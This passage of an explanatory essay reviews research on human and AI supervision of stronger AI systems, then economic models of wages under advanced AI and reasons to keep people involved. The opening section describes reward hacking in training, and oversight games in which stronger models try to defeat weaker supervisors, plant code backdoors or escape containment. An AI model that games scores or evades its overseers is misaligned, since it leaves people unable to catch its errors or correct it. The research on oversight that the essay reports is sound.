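Debate may also help by training systems to behave better before a person checks their work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro et al., 2026) found that models trained through debate were less likely to score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring than models trained in the standard way with AI feedback. That would leave people with less bad work to catch, but the result doesn't show that they would catch the rest.

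### Critiques and smaller parts

An AI can also criticise work directly. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50 per cent more flaws than people without them. This is augmentation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the people added anything to the critiques. Jain and colleagues describe a later case in which OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people at criticism, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

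Critiques may also make supervisors think alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a scientific paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people and one paper, the difference may be chance. But if a shared critique does narrow people's opinions, a hospital or journal that adds reviewers will get less protection than it expects, because the reviewers will tend to overlook the same things.

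Breaking work into parts is meant to replace a judgement nobody can make with several that people can make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that the parts still require judgement, and that nobody has a good method for combining uncertain answers whose errors are related. Suppose a report has ten parts and a supervisor is 95 per cent sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If all the errors would come from one shared cause, the chance could be as high as 95 per cent. The supervisor can't work out which figure to believe just by checking the parts one at a time.

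*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) avoids part of this problem by asking specialists only to rule answers out. A heart specialist may be able to say that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. Suppose each case has K possible answers and a specialist rules out one wrong answer, chosen at random. If r is the share of cases in which this was the AI's answer, the AI's accuracy is

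1 − (K − 1) × r.

With five possible answers and r at 5 per cent, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. The specialists can therefore measure the accuracy of an AI that none of them could match across all the cases. But they can't correct most of its mistakes, because in this example they would identify only a quarter of its wrong answers.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Most of these experiments test one AI at one level of ability, but in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how supervision changes as the supervised system becomes stronger. The supervisors, which were weaker AI models and not people, played four games against models of different strengths. The researchers rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, as in chess, so a model 400 points ahead should win about ten comparisons out of eleven.

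| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI widened, and in debate it approached that 50 per cent.

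These estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a task favours supervisors enough to give them an even chance against a system 400 points stronger. They would have a 76 per cent chance against one 200 points stronger, and two 200-point stages would both succeed about 58 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.76). If the task favours the supervised system, extra stages mostly create more chances to fail.

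The percentages are not forecasts for human supervisors, because Engels and colleagues fitted simple curves to a few simplified games, and people may have knowledge that a weaker AI lacks. The stronger models were also trying to defeat their supervisors, which is harder to guard against than unintentional mistakes. The method carries over best. Researchers could use it to test human supervisors against increasingly capable models and measure how quickly their success falls.

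### Effective supervisors or a formality

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful because AI ability is uneven. A model that is better than people on average may still have weak spots, and AI help can direct people to them. In their experiment, people improved on a more accurate AI by judging the cases where its confidence was low, and did better still when they saw evidence instead of verdicts. On this view, the poor results elsewhere come largely from bad ways of choosing cases and presenting help, which designers can improve.

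The opposing view is that people will keep approving the work without affecting its quality. As the AI improves, its remaining mistakes become rarer and harder to recognise, and supervisors depend more on other AIs to point them out, until they approve whatever those AIs recommend. Their approval might still matter for accountability, but it would no longer be evidence that the work was good.

Comparing how often people approve right and wrong work would show how close they are to that point. On the low-confidence questions in Xu and colleagues' study, people adopted an AI suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Adopting a suggestion is only roughly the same as approving the AI's answer, because people saw two suggestions. If it is counted as approval, the AI was right 38 per cent of the time overall and 43 per cent of the time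 when people approved. Their approval was not quite a formality, but it was very weak evidence that the AI was right.

The optimistic view would gain support if people with AI help caught more of a model's errors than a second AI alone, without rejecting more good work, and if this remained true with stronger models. If approval rates for right and wrong work converged as models improved, even among trained experts with the best available help, supervision would be turning into a formality. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues varied the strength of the AI, so their results can't settle the question. Researchers could run the test on work too hard for them to grade by planting known errors in it, although planted errors may be easier to spot than those a very capable AI makes itself.

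## What economic models say human work is worth

An employer may still want to hire a person who can't improve an AI's work or reliably check it. Her pay depends on how good she is at the job, how much AI there is, and what else the AI could be doing. Economists have worked out what this means for wages if machines can do everything. Most of their results come from assumptions about an economy that has never existed rather than from observation.

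### When the AI is better at both tasks

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) imagines that one unit of computing can produce $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. In his example, a human doctor produces $200 worth of care in an hour, and anything else she did would be worth much less. Suppose she could produce $50 worth of engineering.

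| | Medical care | Engineering | Engineering given up for each $1 of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, one unit of computing | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2.00 |
| Doctor, one hour | $200 | $50 | $0.25 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but the doctor gives up less engineering to provide care, so she has a comparative advantage in medicine. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does engineering and she sees patients, but only $1,050 if they swap. To replace her hour of care, the AI's owner would have to take a fifth of a unit away from engineering and lose $400. Hiring her at any wage between $50 and $200 leaves both her and the owner better off.

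This works because computing is scarce. If the owner could buy more units for less than $1,000 each, he would have them treat patients too, and nobody would pay the doctor more than the cost of the fifth of a unit that could replace her.

| Price of one unit of computing | Most that the doctor's hour can earn |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200, the value of her care |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 |
| $100 | $20 |
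| $25 | $5 |

If she needs to earn $10 an hour to pay for food and rent, she can't live on her wages once a unit costs less than $50. She is as good a doctor in the last row as in the first, and medicine is still her comparative advantage. Comparative advantage implies that there is something worth paying her to do, but it puts no lower limit on the pay.

Better software can also lower the cap. If programmers made the AI ten times more efficient at medicine but no better at engineering, replacing the doctor would cost $40 instead of $400, even with computing at $2,000 a unit. If they improved its engineering just as much, and the price of engineering didn't change, a unit of computing would be worth ten times as much and the cap would stay at $400.

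### Whether computing will stay scarce

Many technologists tell Smith that computing will become too cheap for any of this to matter. He replies that cheaper AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of what AI does best, which keeps the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else high. If income per person reached $10 million a year, people might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

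Smith claims only that well-paid work for everyone is possible. In the introduction to a 2026 repost, he stresses that his argument depends on a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. A shortage of chips limits only AI, but people also need energy and land, and AI's owners could outbid them for both. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but when motor vehicles arrived, owners found better uses for the land and labour that horses required. Smith therefore wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

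Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that this kind of shared scarcity will eventually win. He uses a standard production function,

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ,

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the output of one more worker, a·Y/L. AI that can replace any worker counts as labour, so building more of it increases L.

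This example uses invented values of a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If AI multiplies the labour force by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by half, because land has not grown. Technology would then have to double output from the same inputs to restore the old wage.

Barnett thinks it may well do so for many years, since AI would also speed up research. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would raise productivity by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more AI means lower wages, which could fall below what a person needs to survive. When all workers were human, starvation eventually reduced the supply of labour and pushed wages back up. But an AI worker needs only enough energy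 to run, which may cost less than feeding a person.

He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they will within 100. These odds do not come from the model. He notes that people could live well on dividends, welfare or charity even if their wages were too low to live on.

Smith and Barnett both accept that comparative advantage guarantees no particular wage, and both worry about land and energy, but they disagree about what will limit the supply of AI. Smith points to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy. The study of AI scaling by Sevilla and colleagues found that power and chips were the tightest limits up to 2030, which partly supports both sides. Smith's argument is stronger for the next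 decade or two, while chip factories remain hard to build. Over a longer period, it depends on political protection, because market forces don't prevent data centres from outbidding people for land.

### Tasks that disappear and tasks that appear

Most economists are less worried than Barnett because wages have risen over two centuries of automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) contains the standard model of how this can happen. In the model, the economy's output comes from tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. When machines take over a task, they displace the people who did it, but they also make the economy more productive, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Inventors and firms also create new tasks in which people at first have the advantage.

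Suppose buyers always spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 60 of them. Wages then make up 60 per cent of all income. If machines take over ten more tasks, the share falls to 50 per cent, and total wages rise only if output grows by more than 20 per cent. An automatic checkout that saves a shop little can therefore hurt workers more than a machine that greatly increases output. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten old ones that machines were doing, the wage share returns to 60 per cent.

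History fits this so far. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation, and that "digital media marketing" was not a job in 1950. But these facts don't establish that new tasks caused the rise in wages.

The model assumes that people start with the advantage in new tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that this can't last if machines learn to do everything, because new tasks are mostly old ones in new combinations. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result she wants, writes a request, reads the answer, judges it and tries again. People did all of these long before the job existed. If machines can do every component, they can do the new job as soon as it exists. In the example, the ten new tasks would immediately go to machines, and people would be left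 with 50 tasks, then 40 after the next round.

### Why the last few tasks can pay well

Before that point, people may earn more as machines take over more of their work. In many jobs, one badly done task ruins the whole result. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. The economist Michael Kremer modelled such work in 1993 by multiplying the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

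*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds machines to this model. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can spend longer on the others and do them better.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A job has three tasks, and a worker has six hours. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Alone, she spends two hours on each and produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A machine of quality 1 is only half as good as she is, but if it takes one task she can spend three hours on each of the others, and output rises to 9. Now let the machine improve equally at all three tasks:

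| Quality of machine | Best output with the worker | Output of machines alone | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 6 | 216 | 216 | 0 |

From quality 2 onwards, she spends all six hours on one task. At quality 4, the machine is twice as good at every task as she originally was, and she adds four times as much as when she worked alone. After that, her contribution shrinks, and it reaches zero when the machine matches what she can do with her full attention. If machines cost nothing to run, the last column also shows the most an employer would pay her.

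Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that common measures of "exposure" to AI overstate the danger. These measures average the risk across a job's tasks, so this worker's job would count as two thirds lost just as her work becomes more valuable. This result is derived from a model. It is consistent with the rise in pay of the radiologists described earlier as software took over parts of their work, but growing demand for scans would also explain that rise.

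However, people won't always keep the tasks they do better than AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that comparative advantage can fail as a guide when AI does several steps in a row. For example, a person might do the fourth of seven steps slightly better than the AI, but passing the work to her and back could cost the firm more than the improvement is worth. Their data support part of this argument, since firms are more likely to use AI for a step when AI also does the steps next to it. This is one of the few observed results in the recent theoretical work, and it suggests that a small human advantage in the middle of an automated process won't protect a job.

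*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) applies the bottleneck argument to the whole economy and calls the bottlenecks weak links. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

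In the production function from the X-ray example, Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/H), weak links also hold back growth and make the people who work on them valuable. With ten hours of the doctor's time, even unlimited program capacity would raise output only from 10 to 20. But an extra hour of her time would then add 2 units of output, compared with 0.48 at the start.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that within a given task, machines' productivity in the US has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The figures are preliminary. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around half of past economic growth.

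Their forecasts are more speculative. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that AI would make output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. AI researchers and company leaders expect much more, much sooner. Much of the disagreement is over whether weak links will last. Jones accepts that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of them. A forecast based on past automation is of little use for predicting the effects of a technology that might remove them all at once.

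### Nearly all tasks and all tasks

Korinek and Suh model what happens to wages as machines become able to do nearly all tasks. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that advancing technology steadily raises the limit of what machines can do. Only people can do the tasks beyond that limit. On the rest, a unit of machinery is as productive as a worker. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the economy needs all of them.

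Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery and L the number of workers. People earn more than machines as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

With ten units of machinery per worker, this holds until machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 per cent. After that, too many workers are competing for the remaining 9 per cent, some have to take jobs that machines could do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. Applying Korinek and Suh's formula to one of their examples, in which tasks are especially hard to substitute, gives these figures:

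| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by 85 per cent as machines take over another 9 per cent of tasks. A worker who looked at the wage trend when 80 per cent of tasks were automated would see no sign of the coming fall.

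The table keeps the amount of machinery fixed. In a real economy, profits from automation would pay for more machines, which would make human labour scarcer again and push wages up. With 100 units of machinery per worker instead of ten, people would keep their advantage until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

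| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise forever, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
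| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh chose, "collapse" means a fall to about 36 per cent of the starting wage. In the long run of the AGI scenarios, output grows by 18 per cent a year, and almost all of it goes to the owners of machines. The model doesn't include a cost of living, so it can't be used to judge whether people could survive on the lower wage.

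Wages here depend heavily on whether machines can do all tasks or only nearly all. With the same values, wages keep rising forever as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. That share could halve about every four years and fall to a millionth while wages kept growing, because output would still need those tasks and machines would be extremely abundant. If machines can do every task, wages fall to the machine level however much people save and invest.

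Two features of the model are questionable. First, machines go in a single step from being unable to do a task to doing it as well as a person. In the O-ring example, what the worker adds declines gradually as the machine gets better at the last task. The sudden drop at the last task may therefore be partly due to how Korinek and Suh define automation. Second, the good outcome requires machinery to multiply without limit. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. People lose their advantage after 25 years, even though there are always tasks that only they can do. This agrees with Barnett's argument about land, and it means that keeping a few tasks is not enough by itself to protect wages.

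### Restrepo's world of abundant computing

Restrepo, who built the task-based model with Acemoglu, has since examined its end point in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. That includes physical work, since computers can control machines, and therapy, since he thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch.

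He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which he suggests includes the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, doesn't have to. He proves that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

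Restrepo argues that people would not keep any essential work to themselves for long, though comparative advantage might suggest they would. If AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine, engineering would keep growing while medicine stood still, so extra engineering would become less and less useful. The economy would do better by moving some computing into medicine. Similarly, in trade theory, a very large country that trades with a small one may make both goods itself.

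Once AI does all the bottleneck work, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing needed to replace her. If replacing an hour of her work uses computing that could otherwise produce $40 of output, she earns $40 for that hour, even if the economy is a thousand times larger than today's. People in supplementary work earn less than their replacement cost, because otherwise AI would replace them.

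Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. By those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computers' combined capacity. But he cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

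He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. That can't happen if a competitive economy is already using everyone as productively as possible, so their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as in the zone.

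The proof covers workers as a group, not each worker, and it assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would also need land, and AI's owners might outbid them for it. Restrepo admits this but replies that wages and income from land together would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but a worker who rents her home and owns no land would be poorer if land prices rose. Barnett and Restrepo can therefore both be right given their assumptions, because only Barnett assumes that a fixed resource matters.

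*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the conclusion that people won't be missed. It argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI produces, so human work will shift towards setting goals, checking results and accepting liability. The paper disagrees with Restrepo's premise that AI can do all valuable work, including verification, more than with his reasoning. The experiments on supervision weaken the paper's argument, because people often failed to recognise a stronger AI's mistakes. An employer has little reason to pay for checks that miss errors unless a law or an insurer requires them.

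*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if physical tasks remain costly enough to automate, people can keep a positive share of income even when computing grows without limit. This condition is plausible for the near future because robots still do badly in ordinary homes, but it is less likely to hold permanently.

For people living through the transition, the path to Restrepo's end point matters as much as the end point itself. If computing power limits automation, firms automate gradually and total wages rise steadily. If good software is the limit, each breakthrough can spread at once, and some workers may suddenly lose much of their income while those whose tasks machines can't yet do enjoy large temporary gains.

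### Who decides what AI is for

All of these models treat the direction of technology as given, but companies choose what to build. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that companies put too much effort into imitating people. Workers lose bargaining power when AI substitutes for them, and with it much of their ability to demand a share of the gains, but they keep that power when AI helps them do things that neither workers nor AI could do before. He thinks researchers, executives and politicians all have too much incentive to automate.

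Taxes are one example. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour plus $6 in payroll tax, and a machine could do her job for $33 with no such tax. Her employer saves $3 an hour by replacing her, even though the machine costs $3 an hour more than she does before tax. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson therefore propose taxing labour and equipment more equally, as part of their case for pro-worker AI. They also want more AI expertise within government and public funding for research on technology that complements human workers.

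Gans (2026) argues in *Replaceable but Employed* that a developer who publicly demonstrates a machine can make people's work feel less meaningful before anyone buys the machine. If workers then want higher pay to compensate, the machine becomes a better bargain, so the developer has an incentive to demonstrate it and profits from the harm this causes. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effect.

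Public policy can also change the pace of automation. Korinek and Suh find that slowing it in their AGI scenarios could bring workers significant gains, but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. That loss makes the policy harder to maintain every year, especially if other countries don't follow it.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that governments should favour inventions that raise demand for workers, particularly poorly paid ones, when redistributing income after the fact is difficult or wasteful. Steering becomes more worthwhile as technology begins to reduce the value of labour. Beyond a certain point it becomes less worthwhile, because protecting wages costs more while the work contributes less to output, and governments should then rely more on redistribution.

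In the doctor's example, steering can keep her wage up while the AI still needs her, but holding it far above the price of the computing that would replace her means giving up output. Once most income comes from computing, Restrepo suggests sharing it either through a universal income paid out of the gains or by treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

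## Reasons to keep people involved that do not depend on ability

If AI did every task better than people, including checking other AIs' work, someone who cared only about the quality of the result would have no reason to involve a person. But a defendant might still want a human judge, and a grieving family might want a person to lead the funeral. AI Impacts told its survey respondents to ignore advantages that come from being human, so its forecasts don't cover them.

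*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for involving people. People may contribute abilities or perspectives that AI lacks. Taking part may be valuable in itself, because people learn from it, enjoy it or have to answer for the outcome. In some tasks, people may have no definite goal until they take part.

Fourati and colleagues expect the argument from ability to weaken as AI improves. For example, an AI that invents recipes may need people to taste the food today, but better sensors and robots could take over. The other two grounds don't depend on AI's weaknesses, so better AI doesn't remove them. They do depend on people continuing to value participation, which isn't guaranteed.

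### Goals that form along the way

Suppose a woman asks an AI to design her a house. Applied to her, the argument about goals has four premises:

1. The AI can succeed only by some standard of what makes the house good.
2. For this house, the standard is what she herself endorses.
3. Her standard is incomplete at the start. She wants a "bright family house" but doesn't know whether a larger kitchen is worth half the garden.
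4. She completes the standard by reacting to drafts, and different drafts could have led her to a different standard.

If all four are true, the AI can't do the job properly without her, however good it is at design.

Drafts can affect her goal in several ways. She may realise only when she sees an open-plan room that she has always disliked them. "Bright" may come to mean morning sun in the kitchen. Or she may start out wanting to impress visitors and end up wanting a small house with a workshop. The argument is strongest in the last case, because there was no earlier preference for the AI to discover.

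The second premise excludes a lot of ordinary work. A bridge has to carry its load whatever anyone comes to think of it, and Fourati and colleagues accept that AI can convert units or format references without discussing the goal. The fourth premise needs evidence. Adding an option can make an intermediate one look more attractive, so preferences do depend partly on what people see, but Fourati and colleagues ran no experiment to measure how much. They suggest checking whether people who start with similar aims end up with different ones after seeing different drafts. If everyone ended up wanting the same house, the drafts would probably only have revealed what they already wanted.

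### Whether an AI could skip the exchange

A very capable AI might predict that the woman will eventually want the small house with a workshop, and design it immediately. Fourati and colleagues reply that she might reject the design even if the prediction is right, because she hasn't made the comparisons that would lead her to want it.

The AI could then explain why she would come to prefer it. Fourati and colleagues say that if this persuades her, the AI has only compressed the exchange into one conversation. This reply preserves the argument but makes its conclusion much weaker, because if listening to a persuasive explanation counts as taking part, AI may need very little from people. An AI that can out-persuade champion debaters might also talk her into a house that mainly suits the builder.

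They also argue that exact prediction is often impossible. In their simplest model, a person's goal has two possible states and switches between them with probability ε in each round. The chance of predicting every state over T rounds is at most (1 − ε)^T. With a 5 per cent chance of switching and 100 rounds, this upper limit is about 0.6 per cent.

But the AI doesn't need to predict every change of mind, only which house she will want at the end. In the same model, the chance of getting that right is

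[1 + (1 − 2ε)^T] / 2,

or about 50 per cent after 100 rounds. The AI could design both houses and ask her to choose. She would still have a say, but one question would replace 100 rounds of discussion.

Fourati and colleagues note that a person's goal can develop when she merely accepts or rejects what the AI proposes. Even a long exchange wouldn't require her to do any of the work. A client planning a building would have to see drafts, but the AI could draw them, so nobody would have to hire an architect. The argument therefore supports consulting people as clients, patients and citizens much more than it supports employing them. It supports keeping workers involved mainly when the goal is their own, as it is for a novelist or a scientist following her curiosity.

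There is still a good reason to give her more than a veto. If her goal depends on the drafts she sees, whoever chooses those drafts helps determine her goal. Fourati and colleagues warn of "target collapse", in which AI steers many people towards the same few options. They want systems that let people compare alternatives, return to earlier versions and see how their goals have changed.

### Who answers for a decision

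People can have reason to reject a decision even when it is correct. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) distinguishes safety, which means avoiding certain harms, from legitimacy, which depends on proper procedures and on whether affected people can challenge the decision. If a benefits office applied its rules to every claimant without error but gave nobody a way to object to the rules, more accurate software wouldn't fix the problem.

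This is a strong argument for hearings and appeals, but it doesn't show that a person has to run them. *Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* (2025) argues that human judges should keep the final decision, partly because they can detect bias and understand context. Both are abilities, so they stop being reasons to keep a human judge if AI is better at them.

One reason to keep people involved, given in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), is that people may regard individual human judgement as morally better and more legitimate than decisions made by rule. But the paper also describes findings that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions, so defendants may get less individual attention from human judges than they expect. These findings don't weaken the view that only a fellow citizen, who lives under the same laws,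 should have the authority to imprison someone. Better software can't refute that view either, although people may stop holding it.

Accountability is a more practical reason. Fourati and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must authorise an AI's recommendation because she is responsible for the treatment. If the treatment goes wrong, the patient can demand an explanation from her, and a regulator can take away her licence. But a court can also fine a hospital or an AI company. Accountability requires somebody to answer for the decision, but not necessarily a person who made or approved it.

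European law requires human involvement in some decisions but rarely requires a person to make the whole decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that other laws authorise. *AllotNet* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires effective human oversight of such systems, but that duty doesn't apply yet. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

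Oversight may not achieve much if the overseer can't assess the decision. In the supervision experiments, people adopted an AI's suggestions almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. If a doctor approves a treatment this way, the patient learns who is responsible but hardly anything about whether the treatment is correct. This may also be unfair to the doctor, who takes the blame for a decision she could neither judge nor safely refuse. Making the hospital or the developer liable would be more honest.

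A person's approval means more when she controls something she understands. AllotNet, a system for allocating humanitarian aid, ranks cases using weights that officials can read and set. Officials can also veto its decisions and ask for the reasons. An official who can't rank 10,000 households as well as the program can still decide how much a disability should count compared with a lost home. The AllotNet paper doesn't treat this oversight as a guarantee, but the oversight gives officials a real choice for which they can be held responsible.

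Such a role may not employ many people. AllotNet's rule is that the system "may not reject anyone on its own". Suppose that 10,000 people apply, the system would refuse 1,500 of them, and an official spends 20 minutes reviewing each refusal. These reviews would take 500 hours, about three months of one person's time, compared with more than 3,300 hours if officials reviewed every application.

### What people pay for human work

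People often say they would pay more for work by a person. In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9 per cent said so about creative work. Experiments with real money are less encouraging.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first part of a short story by GPT-4. They told half of them that an AI had written it and led the rest to believe that a published author had. Those who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. But to read the ending, both groups were willing to give up almost exactly the same amount of a 50-cent bonus and do the same amount of dull typing. This was true even of participants who claimed to value human writing more. The stakes were small, and participants were already halfway through the story, so the label might matter more when people choose what to start reading.

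*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared human and AI designers in a small market for computer games, with 1,025 participants. Human designers gave instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds and tried the game between rounds. The AI designer, a language model, wrote a single description for the same agent and never tested the result. Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games by amateurs. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also sold for less than the AI's. Both the amateurs and the professionals had expected to beat the AI.

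Labels showing who designed each game barely changed the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents without them and 6.0 cents with them. But the experiment didn't include purely human work, because an AI wrote the code for every game. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people value art less even when AI only assisted a human artist. Buyers who dislike AI may therefore have valued both kinds of game less. The experiment is good evidence that adding a human designer to an AI product doesn't raise its price, but weaker evidence about products made without AI.

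It also shows a limit to the argument about goals. The human designers had three rounds to discover what they wanted, but the buyers decided what the games were worth. The designers also valued the work itself, as more than 80 per cent were at least moderately proud of their games and most would have paid to keep designing. Watching the AI design a game seems to have slightly reduced their pride, even though their own later games improved.

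People do seem to pay more for human-made work when it is one of a kind. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for physical art prints. Making a print the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 per cent, but of AI-made work by only 21 per cent. Bidders apparently felt that an AI could always produce another. This may explain why the stories and games, which are files anyone can copy, gained nothing from a human maker.

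According to Columbia Business School's summary of related research, people valued human-made art more when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. Labelling art as human-made may therefore add more value as AI art becomes common, provided buyers can trust the label.

Without trustworthy labels, AI can get the credit that people mean to give to human artists. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether people or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 per cent, not far above chance. Participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent when others judged the same pictures. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third had an AI-made favourite that they believed was human-made.

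The evidence about help and advice is mixed. In the first experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice, whichever source the label named. Earlier studies had found that an AI label lowered ratings. But writing good advice is only a small part of care. A patient may want a nurse to sit with him because she has chosen to spend her time on him, and a test of written advice can't measure the value of that.

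In sport and ceremony, a human participant is often part of what people want. Sprinters still compete even though motorcycles are faster, and chess players still have an audience decades after machines surpassed them. These human roles are the safest from automation because replacing the person with a machine would change the event.

### How much work these preferences could support

Imas expects a growing "relational sector", in which the human element is part of what customers buy. He includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Richer households already spend more on these services. He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

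The 50 million figure is a poor measure of how many jobs depend on a preference for people. Schools employ teachers mainly because somebody has to teach, and parents might accept fewer of them if AI taught better. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell uses a much narrower category, American arts, entertainment and recreation, where wages come to less than 0.6 per cent of national output. That share is probably too low, because it leaves out nurses and priests.

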